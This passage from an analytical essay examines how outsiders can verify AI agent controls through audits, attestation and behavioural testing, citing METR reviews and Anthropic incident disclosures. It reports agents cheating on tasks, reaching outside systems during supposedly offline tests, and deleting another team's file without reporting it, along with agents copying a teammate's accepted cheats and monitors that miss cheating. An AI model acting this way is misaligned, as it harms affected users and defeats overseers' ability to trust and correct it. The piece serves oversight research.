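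This was a fairly light review of one company, based solely on the internal version of the report. That is hardly reassuring for outsiders, since reading the unpublished examples was enough to change the assessment. A careful reader of the 186-page public report could still have come away with too favourable a view. The word "monitoring" can also mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action, but a customer who hears only that agents are "monitored" may assume that their actions can be blocked.

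Sometimes the operator doesn't know that a control has failed either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, noted that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic also discovered that its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Preparing for an outside reviewer exposed a failure that the company's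 own search had missed, much as the public logs exposed certificates that Symantec had overlooked.

Unlike a public log, an audit may leave readers unable to check its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could tell readers that redactions had occurred and describe them in general terms, so the public got an honest summary it mostly couldn't verify. The summary's value depends on METR's independence. There is some evidence of this, since in May METR (2026) published its finding that a section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. The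 signatories of the White House Accord, who are due to hire auditors by 31 December, will have to settle similar questions about access and redaction.

This kind of review also takes far more work than a browser's check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside four companies during one month. Thousands of companies now run agents, and few could arrange a similar review.

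### Testing behaviour

Outsiders can also test an agent's behavior without examining its operator's controls. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests on AI models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

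The estimates are imprecise, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large for imprecision to explain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It also says it pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

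The results describe models, so they can't show whether a particular company has a control. A company could put strict checks around Gemini 3.8 Flash and none around Astra, and the models' scores would stay the same. An experiment by the security vendor Cogent illustrates the difference between a model and the controls around it. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat, both with and without a single fixed policy at the tool call. The policy cut successful cheats by roughly 79%.

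Agents may also behave differently at work than in tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

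Testers can miss cheating even in their own tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. NIST likewise says its figures reflect what its current tool detected, and makes no absolute claim about any model.

### Yes-or-no properties and matters of degree

A browser can act on encryption automatically because encryption is close to a yes-or-no property, but the quality of a policy is a matter of degree. A policy that stops 90% of leaks and also blocks 5% of harmless messages might suit a bank but not a design studio. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint about AI safety as a whole, which is that companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She therefore worries that people are discussing auditing before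 they have agreed on what to audit.

Agent control includes both kinds of property, and outsiders can see only some of them.

| Part of agent control | Kind of property | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The request has a valid signature from its operator | Yes or no | The website that receives it |
| The token names the customer and limits the agent's access | Yes or no | The service that receives it |
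| A check runs before every tool call, and the host obeys "deny" | Yes or no | The operator, or outsiders through attestation |
| Nobody has altered the log since a given time | Yes or no | Anyone who kept a hash from that time |
| The log contains enough to reconstruct what happened | Degree | An auditor or investigator |
| The policy blocks the right actions | Degree | The operator or an auditor, using judgement |
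| The agent rarely attempts anything harmful | Degree | Anyone who can test the agent |

Identity is therefore the easiest part for outsiders to check. Runtime control is harder to verify because outsiders can't see whether the check always runs or how good the policy is. Attestation can help show whether the check always runs, but people still have to judge the policy.

Gatekeepers can turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no test by setting a threshold. Chrome's deadline for P-256 authority keys does this for encryption, which also varies in strength. A marketplace for agents could require them to get a person's approval for every payment above $500, and test each agent for this before listing it. But adopters may do only what the threshold requires, as the owners of unenforced DMARC policies did, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.
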